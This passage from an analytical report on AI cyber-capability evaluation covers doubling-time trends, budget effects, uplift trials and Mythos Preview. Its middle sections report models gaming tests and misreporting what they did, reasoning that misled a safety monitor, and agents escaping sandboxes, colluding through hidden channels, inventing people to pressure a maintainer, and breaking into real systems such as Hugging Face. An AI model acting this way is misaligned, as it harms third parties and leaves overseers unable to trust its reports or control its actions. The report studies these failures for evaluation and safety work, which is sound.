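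AISI checked whether the 4.7-month doubling time depended on a single model by leaving out each model in turn, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check does not account for uncertainty in the task lengths. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those. For most tasks in the whole set, it relies on experts' estimates of how long the work would take. Such estimates can change substantially. AISI first estimated that The Last Ones would take an expert 14 hours and later changed this to 20, although it does not use cyber ranges like this one to calculate horizons.

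The token budget affects the measured rate of progress as well as the scores themselves. For models released in the year to mid-2026, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, a difference that would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five. Newer models benefit more from a large budget, so a fixed low cap makes progress look slower than it is.

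Other groups have found broadly similar rates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR's data on software tasks imply 4.2 months since late 2024. All three estimates use the same general method, which judges a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI model. They support the claim that the horizon doubles in months rather than years, but not a forecast of when a model will reach a particular level.

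### How much a failure should lower an estimate

The value of a failed test depends on how often a capable model would also have failed it. An illustration with invented numbers makes this concrete. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. A model without the ability fails the test 95% of the time and gets lucky in the other 5%. The test is poorly run, so a model with the ability fails it 40% of the time. If the model fails, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it has the ability:

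(0.5 × 0.40) ÷ (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30.

The failure lowers the estimated chance that the model has the ability from 50% to about 30%, which would reassure few people if the ability were dangerous enough. If the testers worked much harder to elicit the ability, so that a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, the same result would lower the estimate from 50% to 5%.

A very low token cap can make a failure uninformative. If a capable model would fail 95% of the time because it runs out of tokens, it fails as often as an incapable one, and a failure leaves the estimated chance that the model is capable at 50%. Repeating the test doesn't help, because every attempt has the same cap. Tests of whether a model could complete The Last Ones had this problem when they were capped at 10 million tokens.

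Nobody knows how often a capable model would fail, but evaluators can look for signs that such failures would be rare. One sign is that the score has stopped rising as the budget grows. METR (2026) considers a raw score adequate if spending was reasonable to begin with and more of it barely changes the score, but not if returns to spending are still high. Wei and colleagues want evaluators to increase the number and length of attempts until scores level off, and to show that they have done so. A score that has levelled off can still understate what a model can do, because a faulty scaffold or an unclear instruction can hold it down at any budget, as happened with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

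Refusals can also lower a score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, though a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. A model might also underperform on purpose. In December 2025, AISI reported that models could sometimes do this when told to, but that it had no evidence of them trying it unprompted.

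### When a weak result is good evidence

Some failures are still informative, because some models stop improving even when they have plenty of tokens left. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still making progress at 100 million tokens, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* contrasts it with Mythos Preview, which levelled off only after completing most of the steps. Sonnet 4.5's failure is therefore fairly good evidence that it could not have finished the attack under a similar set-up, even with a much larger token budget.

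This kind of evidence still doesn't show why a model scored low. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the model's progress whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan on track. A better scaffold might fix a planning problem but probably not a lack of hacking skill. AISI had also made no special effort to get the open-weight models to perform their best, and thought it had slightly underestimated them.

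Evaluators may also get more out of a model than many attackers would. They switch off filters, start each attempt with a fresh copy of the target and, in AISI's capture-the-flag tests, tell the model whether it has succeeded. A novice with an ordinary account has fewer of these advantages and may give up after a few failures. A score from a small budget could be more informative about what a novice can do with the model than the highest score the model can reach.

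*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that tries to account for this by tying the resources for elicitation to those of the attackers the developer is worried about. The assessors approved of the principle but wanted more detail on the resources the developer assumed those attackers would have. Without it, an outsider cannot tell whether a model's failure on a test rules out misuse by a criminal gang or only by someone working alone.

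Evaluators could publish results for a range of budgets instead of choosing a single attacker to model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does this for a public set of hacking challenges, counting a challenge as solved at a given budget only if the model solved it without spending more than that. The success rate rises steadily with spending, and readers can look up the rate at the budget of the attacker they have in mind.

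Token prices alone do not keep poorer attackers out. At mid-2026 prices, a 100-million-token run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of the three and did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. Lack of skill, of a suitable scaffold or of access to a strong model without safeguards probably holds back more attackers than token prices do. As prices fall, more people can also afford larger budgets, so an evaluator who tests only at a low budget because the likely attackers are poor will need to retest the same model.

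## Cheating and unauthorised actions during tests

A test can also make a model look more capable than it is. In a capture-the-flag task, testers take the flag as proof that the model found and exploited a weakness. A model that copies the flag from a published solution gets the same score as one that hacked the system.

Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the records of CAISI's past tests for cheating, by which they mean solving a task in a way that undermines what the test measures. Some models had found the answers to old hacking puzzles online. Others had satisfied the automatic scoring without doing the task. One test required models to exploit a particular software flaw, but for some tasks the scoring system only checked whether the target server had stopped responding. Some models crashed the server by crude means unrelated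 to the flaw.

At least 4.8% of runs on that test succeeded through cheating, compared with 0.3% on Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles. If a model solved 10% of a test's tasks without cheating, another 4.8 points from cheating would raise its score by nearly half. CAISI found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. For example, every model tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, and none ever guessed right. Failed attempts don't inflate a score, but they show how a model behaves when it gets stuck.

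### AISI's count of attempts

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts attempts to cheat. It defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its explicit rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model intends to deceive. An AI monitor read the record of each run, including the model's actions and any available reasoning. The monitor may have missed some cases, so the rates are lower bounds.

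All five models tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With about 475 runs per model, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview.

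AISI saw no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, but five models from two developers are too few to rule one out. AISI thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. The cheating rates are therefore not a reason to discount its cyber range results. But its reviewers can only catch cheating they recognise, and AISI expects more capable models to find methods that are harder to spot.

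### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

The easiest check is to ask the model whether it did anything prohibited. When AISI asked, the models did not consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been an honest misunderstanding of the rules.

Another check is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but it often showed no sign of cheating. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model controls how much it writes at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model's reasoning did address whether an action would be cheating, and the model took the action anyway.

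A model's written reasoning can lead a monitor to treat a violation as acceptable. In one incident, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results.

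### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers who catch cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate, rather than the 80% AISI used. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same way.

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a much wider interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

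The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. New models would take about 19 months to improve that much at the 4.2-month doubling time that METR's data imply for software tasks. The choice of estimate also changes the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos.

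The best estimate depends on why the model cheated. If it cheated mainly on tasks it could not have finished honestly, counting those attempts as failures is about right. If it cheated to save time on tasks it could have finished honestly, the 11.3-hour estimate is too low. Testers could find out by closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

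### Actions against real people and systems

Some shortcuts involved actions outside the test. In the AISI exercise of July 2026, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in a combined 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project and invented people to put pressure on the maintainer, who refused to approve it.

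These counts are a poor basis for comparing the models. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions also relied on access details that another developer's agent had left in public (OpenAI, 2026).

The test set-up also contributed. AISI had left internet access on and the developers' filters off, and had told the agents which networks they could attack but not what they could use the internet for. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

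OpenAI had a more damaging incident the same month while testing models on ExploitGym, a very hard set of 898 hacking tasks, in an environment without direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used previously unknown flaws to get out of the environment, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The agents were supposed to work separately but had found a way to exchange messages. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved.

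The break-in did not improve their scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scoring also checked how they got it.

In other cases, the agents did not have to break out. Irregular, which runs tests for both OpenAI and Anthropic, mistakenly gave models internet access in an environment where their instructions said they had none. An OpenAI model attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models running in the same firm's environment gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these three incidents among 141,006 runs, and later found a fourth in records that its first search had missed.

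Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models had said they believed the systems were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after finding that Mythos 5 tended to explain away strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and that clearer evidence hardly changed its behaviour unless the evidence was unambiguous.

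The public record of such incidents is incomplete. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes OpenAI agents that made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki. OpenAI had chosen not to announce the incident, saying it resembled ones already disclosed. No US law required OpenAI to disclose it, although the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, according to Fortune (2026). A developer that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither, so the number of known incidents is a poor measure of how a developer's models behave.

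### Equal ability, different risk

A capability score doesn't measure a model's propensity to take unauthorised actions. Two models can score the same on a hacking test even if one stays within the exercise and the other goes on to enter someone's real network. The second is more dangerous to run with internet access, even for a user who means no harm.

Anthropic has the clearest evidence that training can make a model more willing to take unauthorised actions. It built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and made the hacking easy, so that the result would depend on willingness rather than skill. None of its eight production models carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained in a way that encouraged cheating carried it out in 38% of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 never did, so the extra training caused the change in behaviour.

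In another simulation, the only solution to a hacking task lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%, so the more capable model was not more willing to take such actions here. The exact rates mean little, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also took the harmful actions only when they had correctly judged the people or systems involved to be fake.

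Single incidents are even weaker evidence of propensity. In one of the real cases, an internal Anthropic model about as capable as Mythos 5 realised that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic first presented this as a hopeful sign, but when it replayed that moment many times, the model stopped in only about 5% of replays.

Propensity also depends heavily on circumstances. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. In replays of the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A measured propensity applies only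 to the set-up tested, and a rate from a test without safeguards may greatly overstate what a customer would see.

Developers can't yet rely on pre-release tests to find these tendencies. Anthropic's audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality.

### Cheating as evidence of ability

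These cases can also be read the opposite way, because a model that breaks out of a sealed environment to steal the answers has shown a great deal of hacking ability, perhaps more than the test required. OpenAI (2026) took this view of the Hugging Face incident, saying it implied that abilities seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings". It added that models could find new ways into real systems without seeing their source code.

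This is true of that incident. The agents found previously unknown flaws and used them against a working company, which no simulated network can fully imitate. Hugging Face also had active defenders, who detected and stopped the intrusion, but only after the agents had entered its production systems.

The incident is weaker evidence of what one model can do alone, because many agents pooled their discoveries over several days, using an enormous amount of computing. An attacker with enough money could still arrange the same thing. OpenAI states in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets in tests. The incident does not contradict this, because the internal model led the break-in.

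Most cheating requires much less skill. Finding a published answer shows only that a model can search the web, and crashing a server doesn't show that it can exploit a particular flaw. The Claude models in the incidents at Irregular mostly got in by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. How often a model cheats is therefore a poor guide to its ability, and the difficulty of the shortcuts it takes is a better one.

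Evaluators usually count every cheating attempt as a failure, which can understate a model's capability. This keeps an answer copied from the web from inflating a score, but it also gives no credit to a model that broke into a well-protected system to get the answer. An evaluator who counted only solutions reached without cheating on the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks would have given the agents that broke into Hugging Face a score of zero.

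## The RAND trial: did AI help people attack?

In the tests described so far, models worked on their own. A model that can't complete an attack alone might still help a person complete one. AISI therefore commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure how much leading chatbots helped non-experts attack computer systems. The trial, published in May 2026, found little clear benefit. Four weeks later, RAND reported that newer models could solve all the same challenges with almost no human help.

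### What an uplift study estimates

Measuring uplift means comparing how well people do with and without AI. Researchers can't observe both for the same person, because someone who has solved a challenge can't attempt it again for the first time. Instead, they randomly split people into two groups, give one group AI, and compare the average results. The groups then differ in skill and motivation only by chance, so a large gap in their results probably comes from the AI.

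A success rate without a control group can mislead. If 60% of people complete an attack with a chatbot and 55% complete it without one, the chatbot has added little.

The answer also depends on what the control group is allowed to use, because a chatbot will look much less useful next to a human expert than next to a search engine. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. Some studies limited the control group to ordinary internet searches, while others gave it human experts or different software.

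Organisations also disagree on what "uplift" means. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, AISI uses it for studies of how bad actors might use AI for real-world harm, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, uses it for differences between versions of a model.

Keeping the control group away from AI is hard when anyone can open a chatbot on their phone. Cheating makes the measured uplift too small. If a fifth of the control group secretly used AI and benefited as much as everyone else, the trial would measure a true uplift of 20 percentage points as only 16. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites, and offering amnesty afterwards to people who admit they broke the rules.

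Participants also know whether they have AI, and believing that it helps may make them try harder. This is a problem if the aim is to isolate the model's ability, but it matters less for estimating risk, since real attackers also know when they are using AI.

A harder problem is that researchers can't recruit criminals, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives and usually much less time. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study worried that if the tasks didn't resemble the real world, nobody should care about the measured uplift.

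### The trial and its results

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants. Half had access to AI. The researchers sorted participants into skill tiers, from novices to technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

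The challenges covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They formed three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. Participants had eight hours. The models were among the best available in August 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. People used them as chatbots, asking for advice and doing the work themselves.

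The uplift from AI in completing a whole chain was generally not statistically significant across the skill tiers. Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains with or without AI, so there was little to compare.

On the easiest chain, the estimated uplift was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. If the 18-point estimate is right, about one more novice would complete the chain with AI for every five or six who tried. Aguirre and colleagues think the difference between the groups may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern in other studies in which AI helps the least skilled people most, but they call the evidence for it limited.

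Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. AI seemed to help more by giving people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, than by improving their work throughout. This matters for risk because a beginner who gets past the first obstacle may keep trying. The researchers advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

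A much smaller study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), describes similar help. One of its two authors, a computing student who had never hacked anything, worked through beginners' and competition challenges with an AI agent over almost a year. Schachner and Wachter concluded that the agent made starting easier by giving her an overview and a structure to follow. The study had only one participant, who was also an author, and no control group, so it can't show how much she would have learned without the agent.

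Speed showed a similar pattern in the RAND trial. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant either, and they are harder to interpret than the completion rates because they cover only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished. If it helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would raise the AI group's average time, and the true gain in speed would be larger than 2.2 times.

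Refusals also held people back. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore tested models roughly as the public would have used them, unlike AISI's tests with safeguards removed, so it can't show how much better participants would have done with a model that never refused.

Some of those refusals may have resulted from how people worded their requests. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the refusals in a live hacking competition occurred in chats with people who had little experience of AI. Safeguards that mostly stop clumsy requests will become less effective as people get better at asking.

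### What the trial could and could not rule out

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that AI made no difference. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but can never support it. A confidence interval is more useful because it shows which effect sizes are compatible with the data.

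Suppose, for example, that 80 of the 157 participants were novices, with 40 in each group, and that 59% of those with AI completed the easiest chain compared with 41% of the others. These figures are invented, apart from the gap of 18 points. The standard error of the gap would be

√(0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 40 + 0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.11, or 11 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it would run from roughly −4 to 40 percentage points. Such data would be equally consistent with a chatbot that slightly hindered novices and one that helped an extra four in ten succeed.

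With 40 novices in each group, the trial would also probably miss a true uplift of 18 points, because the result would be statistically significant only about 37% of the time. Raising that to the usual target of 80% would take nearly 120 novices in each group. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter standard of significance for new claims, which would raise the number needed to about 200 per group.

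Few uplift studies are close to the RAND trial in size. The median among those that Paskov and colleagues discussed was 110 participants in total.

The comparison between skill tiers is even less certain, because it subtracts one uncertain estimate from another. With 40 people in every group, the margin of error on the difference between 18 and 5 points would be around 30 points. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI helps novices more than technical people, although that may be true.

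The failures on the harder chains are more informative. If 78 people with AI tried a chain and none finished, the true completion rate for people like them would probably be below 4%. Nearly all the participants failed, so the trial is good evidence that the chatbots of August 2025 did not turn most people into capable attackers within a working day.

However, even a low completion rate could matter if enough people tried. If the true rate were 2%, a group of 78 people would have no successes about a fifth of the time, but 10,000 people making the same attempt would have about 200. The trial also couldn't show what a determined person would achieve in several weeks, or with a different kind of attack. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that uplift studies in general have to focus on a few routes to harm, and that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

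A regulator who wanted reassurance from such a trial would have to decide beforehand how much uplift is too much. Halsey recommends doing this with equivalence testing, in which researchers name the smallest effect that would matter, say 10 points, and then test whether the data exclude anything that large. The invented example above would fail this test because its interval reaches 40 points.

### Newer models on the same challenges

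In June 2026 RAND published a second test using the same challenges. This time the researchers gave them to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and they stepped in only minimally, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

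These results are for AI as of April 2026, so the trial's main finding was already out of date when RAND published it in May. Nearly everyone with a chatbot and eight hours had failed to complete the harder chains, but RAND concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now complete them.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the test, because RAND's own researchers ran the agent. They knew what a working attack on these systems looked like and would have noticed when a process had hung. A beginner might have given up at that point, or never got the software running. RAND acknowledges that some people would still find installation daunting, but thinks the obstacle is shrinking, partly because a chatbot can explain the steps.

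In at least one case, a model also found and used the progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Some of the times and costs may therefore understate what an attack on an untouched system would take. RAND treats this reuse as a danger in itself, because an organisation that cleans up only part of a break-in may leave the next agent an easy way in.

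Nearly everyone failed in eight hours, while an agent succeeded in one, a gap far too large for a few hung processes or a shortcut to explain.

The biology laboratory trial mentioned earlier found no significant uplift, possibly because written advice cannot replace practical experience. But in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models had often given participants incorrect advice, and that 2026 models were more accurate. Better models might therefore change that result as well. However, somebody still has to handle the equipment in a laboratory, whereas in hacking the agent can carry out the whole attack.

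### Better models, or no person in the way?

Between its tests, RAND switched to newer models and had them run commands themselves instead of advising a person. Its results don't show which change mattered more.

Tang and colleagues provide some evidence, because they tested people and AI agents with the same models on the same new challenges. They followed 41 participants in a 24-hour university hacking competition. The participants used an assistant that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. The researchers also ran four agents with each model.

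The best agent, using Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95. The same agent scored 4,300 with Opus 4.1, enough for fifth place. RAND had given its participants Opus 4.1 as one of their chatbots, so the weak results in its trial may partly reflect how people used the models. The comparison is rough because the challenges were different and Tang and colleagues' agents had up to three attempts at each.

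The competition records suggest that participants did little to check the AI's work. Before the event, most said they would want to understand the AI's code and commands before running them. During the event, the median time between the AI suggesting a command and the participant pasting back the output was 23 seconds, and participants rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after reviewing them. The challenge designer, who reviewed some of the chats, thought participants who worked this way were mostly acting as a link between the AI and the computer. An agent can run the commands itself, and little human judgement is lost when it replaces people who barely check them.

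Many participants also gave the AI too little to work with. The most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Some of the weakest teams did this repeatedly, hoping for a better answer, but it worked less often than their other requests. The strongest participants told the AI their own theories about the challenge and described in detail what they had observed.

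Better models matter too. The leading agent's score dropped to 1,100 when it used Haiku 3.5, the weakest of the three models, so RAND probably needed both changes to get such a different result. Running the trial's 2025 models as agents on the original challenges would show how much each change contributed.

Tang and colleagues' study had no control group without AI, so it can't give an uplift figure.

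### People working with agents

By November 2026, Yu, Zhang and colleagues had run a randomised study of people using an AI agent (*Beyond Automation*, 2026). They recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attack on a network to find its weaknesses. They matched the participants into 20 pairs, mainly by penetration testing experience, and randomly chose one person in each pair to use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. The other worked without AI. Each participant had eight hours and an identical copy of the network.

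The researchers awarded points for each proven weakness according to its severity. They also ran the agent once by itself, with the same time limit.

| | People without AI | People with the agent | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of proven weaknesses | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Got into the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Actions outside the permitted targets, in total | 8 | 505 | 73 |

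The person with the agent beat their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs. Although this study was about a quarter the size of RAND's, the effect was large enough to be clearly significant. The agent cost around 5% of the roughly $150 that each participant received.

Several differences could explain why Yu and colleagues found so much more uplift than RAND. They gave their participants an agent instead of a chatbot. They also used a newer model, which they chose partly because it rarely interrupted authorised work with refusals. Their scoring gave credit for every weakness found, so it could detect improvements that a test of whole attacks would miss. Their study also included nobody like RAND's complete novices, since all 40 participants broke into the outer part of the network.

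AI helped some people more than others. The highest score, 158, went to someone working without it. The group without AI also found eleven serious weaknesses that nobody with AI found. Most people with the AI agent got into the internal network by the same route, so a defender who closed it might have stopped many of them.

The agent's own result seems to contradict RAND's finding that people now need little skill. Working alone, the agent scored above the average for people who used it, but it never got into the internal network. In some cases, people made a difference by overruling the agent. When it reported that it was out of options, one participant told it to keep looking, and it then found a way in. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

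However, a single failed run is weak evidence that the agent needed a person. Seven of the 20 people who used it didn't get in either. If the agent alone had the same 65% chance of success as they did, it would still fail about one run in three. The DeepSeek model also differed from those in RAND's test, and the network was more open-ended than RAND's challenges. A person's skill probably matters most on targets that are slightly too hard for the agent alone, which will change with each new model.

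The people with the agent were much more likely to attack systems without permission. Fifteen of the 20 did so at least once, compared with two of those working without AI, although four people accounted for most of the 505 unauthorised actions. Sometimes the agent moved on to a forbidden network without asking. In one case, it offered such a network as an option, treated the participant's choice as permission, and continued even after identifying the network as off limits. So having a person in charge of an agent does not reliably prevent the unauthorised actions that AISI and OpenAI saw when agents worked alone.

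### What to measure when the agent does the work

The three columns of Yu and colleagues' results suggest a better design for future studies. Most uplift studies compare people with AI and people without it. Adding an agent working alone makes it possible to estimate a second quantity:

what the person adds = result of person and agent together − result of agent alone.

If this is close to zero, the user's skill hardly matters, and testers can learn most of what they need by running the agent, which is much easier than running an uplift study. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that an uplift study can't simply be rerun on a new model, as a benchmark can, because it needs new participants. RAND's trial took about five months, while testing an agent on the same challenges takes hours.

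Trials with people are still necessary if the person adds a lot. Yu and colleagues' results show that whether the person does can depend on the outcome chosen. In their results, the person added nothing to the average score but may have been essential for getting into the internal network.

People working without AI are also becoming a less realistic comparison group. METR (2026) had this problem when it repeated an earlier trial in which AI had slowed experienced programmers down by 20%. Many developers declined to join the new trial because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks their absence probably made AI look less helpful than it was, and considers the data unreliable. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, and 159 had used AI for it in the past year. Only about 9% of those 159 mainly used a chatbot. The survey was voluntary and nearly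 all the replies came from China, but it suggests that few practitioners still work in either of the ways RAND compared, without AI or with a chatbot.

A study could instead give the control group the best AI that attackers can already get, such as an agent running an open-weight model. This would show what a new model adds, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to release it. But small increases can add up unnoticed. If each of five new models raised novices' completion rate by 10 points, the rate could go from 20% to 70%, even though a trial of RAND's size would usually miss each 10-point increase. Also comparing every model with the same fixed starting point would reveal the total change.

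Trials with people would be most useful for studying the parts of an attack that an agent doesn't do for its user. A study could give novices a blank laptop and a goal, and record how many get an agent running, get past its refusals and keep going after a failure. RAND's second test included none of these steps. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing on bottlenecks, the tasks where a little extra help would quickly lead to more successful attacks. For a novice in 2026, installing the agent may be a bigger bottleneck than writing an exploit.

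Researchers also need to decide which users they are asking about. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse how well the public uses AI today with how well it would use a model several years after release. RAND's trial addressed how well people used AI in the autumn of 2025, but their later ability matters more for a decision to release a model, especially an open-weight one.

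In Tang and colleagues' competition, 64% of the people who knew little about hacking but had used AI a lot for security challenges got middling or high scores. Among those with neither kind of experience, 85% solved at most one challenge. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, and the first group may have been more able in other ways. But if practice with AI explains even part of the difference, uplift will rise as the public gets more practice, even if the models stay the same. Researchers could estimate that rise by training some of their novices to use the agent before the trial starts.

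## Claude Mythos Preview: test scores and flaws in real software

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme of the same name, it gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use it, with up to $100 million in usage credits, to find flaws in their own products and in open-source code.

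Anthropic based this decision on its judgement of the risk, which it drew partly from benchmark scores and partly from flaws the model had found in software that people use. Anthropic's own capability thresholds did not require the decision. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model says that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains those thresholds.

### The evidence at launch

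Mythos Preview scored high on the benchmarks, but several of the scores gave little indication of how far its abilities went. On Cybench, it solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic gave it, every time, and Anthropic concluded that the test was no longer informative. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

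Anthropic also tested whether Mythos Preview could exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. For the test, Anthropic removed some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which limits what a compromised program can reach. Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models, but nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had already fixed. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when Anthropic excluded those two flaws.

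In tests by outsiders, the model failed AISI's industrial range and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with current updates.

The flaws the model found in real software were more striking than its test scores. Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Nobody had planted these flaws for a test, and there was no published solution for the model to copy.

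Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic kept most details secret because the flaws were still unpatched. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will later prove that it had them at the time but do not show how serious the flaws are. It also did not say how many flaws an older model would have found with the same effort.

### Finding, exploiting and fixing

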